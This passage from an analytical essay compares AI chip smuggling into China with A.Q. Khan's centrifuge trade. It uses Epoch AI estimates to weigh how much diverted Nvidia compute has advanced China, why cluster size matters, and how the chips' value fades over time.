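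Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's denials had misled officials deciding on licences for China. At the December hearing Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and he replied, "It was not a lie." Deutscher also reports that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting the company on its block list, which would mean the list restricted sales less than it appeared to.

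Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 diverted chips is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so "a drop in the bucket" could be a fair description relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales. But the controls are about China, where those chips make up about a third of AI computing power.

Nvidia has also argued that smuggled chips are of little use. Huang told shareholders in June that data centres built with them were a dead end because smugglers could not get support or repairs, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Lack of repairs must shorten a server's life. Still, Epoch AI notes that Chinese buyers may pay one and a half to two times the normal price, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines soon failed. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents that show Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models,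 renting banned servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

### When a few shipments are enough

A leak of 660,000 chips is harder to call an enforcement failure than a leak of centrifuges. A nuclear programme needs a limited set of equipment, and once it has enough, later seizures make little difference. Khan's early deliveries to Iran, for example, included working machines that the Iranians could copy, and no customs service could undo that.

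Libya achieved far less, despite receiving far more. It had not enriched uranium when it gave up its programme in December 2003. The rotors for its 10,000 centrifuges never arrived, and a centrifuge cannot work without one.

If a centrifuge programme needs 100 kinds of part and receives only 99, it cannot build a working machine. Enforcers can therefore miss nearly everything else if they block one difficult part, such as a steel rotor, that the buyer cannot make. This makes the nuclear case less discouraging than it sounds, but it did not help against Iran, which received whole machines.

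A simple count of what got through is misleading in both cases. The two containers Tahir sent to Iran may have mattered more than everything SCOPE shipped.

### Computing power adds up

Each smuggled H100 is useful on its own. If customs officers stop half of the smuggled chips, Chinese companies gain roughly half as much computing power from smuggling, so even a control that misses many chips can slow them down.

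A rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures is that smuggling has put China's AI computing power about six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The listed cases, at just under 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China acquired lawfully or made itself, which must therefore be about 1.2 million. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled raises China's total by about 55 per cent. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 55 per cent increase takes about six months. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives about three months, and the high end about eleven.

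This calculation is crude. China's lawful supply probably grows more slowly than world sales, which would make the smuggled chips worth more time. But without them, companies would have rented more computing power in Malaysia or bought more Chinese chips, which would make the smuggled chips worth less time. The controls still seem to have had a large effect. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's, China had only about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power, even with the smuggled chips.

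### The value of one large cluster

Training a large model requires thousands of chips in one place, joined by fast connections. Two thousand chips spread among 200 companies cannot do the job of 2,000 in a single cluster, so who receives the smuggled chips can matter as much as how many there are.

A small delivery of chips could be decisive. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would fit in 256 servers costing about $72 million at the EarthMade price. American prosecutors say that Company-1 sent seven times that value to China in a few weeks of 2025. Leading models now need much larger clusters, but a few successful shipments to one capable company could do more than a much larger number of chips scattered among universities and small firms.

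There is evidence of both small and large sales. Many of the Chinese sellers interviewed in 2024 had only dozens of chips, and one said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Another described an order of 2,000, and a third broker arranged one worth $120 million for an appliance company. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) repeats an allegation that DeepSeek trained models on Blackwell chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. If that is true, someone has assembled smuggled chips into a cluster that an important AI company can use.

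Traces in the AI models are weaker evidence of diversion. Researchers reported signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models in November, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but a company could leave the same traces by renting Blackwell servers abroad.

How much a leak matters also depends on the purpose of the control. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities would fill seven servers, which would make no difference to the race to build the largest models but may be enough for a defence laboratory working on one weapon. If Washington wants to keep these chips out of Chinese military research altogether, even small leaks matter, much as they did for the governments that tried to keep centrifuges from Iran. Nvidia has argued in its export licence applications that the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology,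 a claim Warren disputes.

Smuggled chips lose importance with time, which gives the enforcers of chip controls an advantage that Khan's pursuers lacked. In the third quarter of 2026, the American chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips, three times Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled in two years. Smugglers have to move more computing power every year to keep their share. They did so in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the amount smuggled roughly tripled from the year before, though it thinks recent arrests may have slowed the trade. Centrifuge designs do not go out of date in this way. Khan's were already decades old when he sold them to Libya, but centrifuges built from them would still have made bomb fuel.
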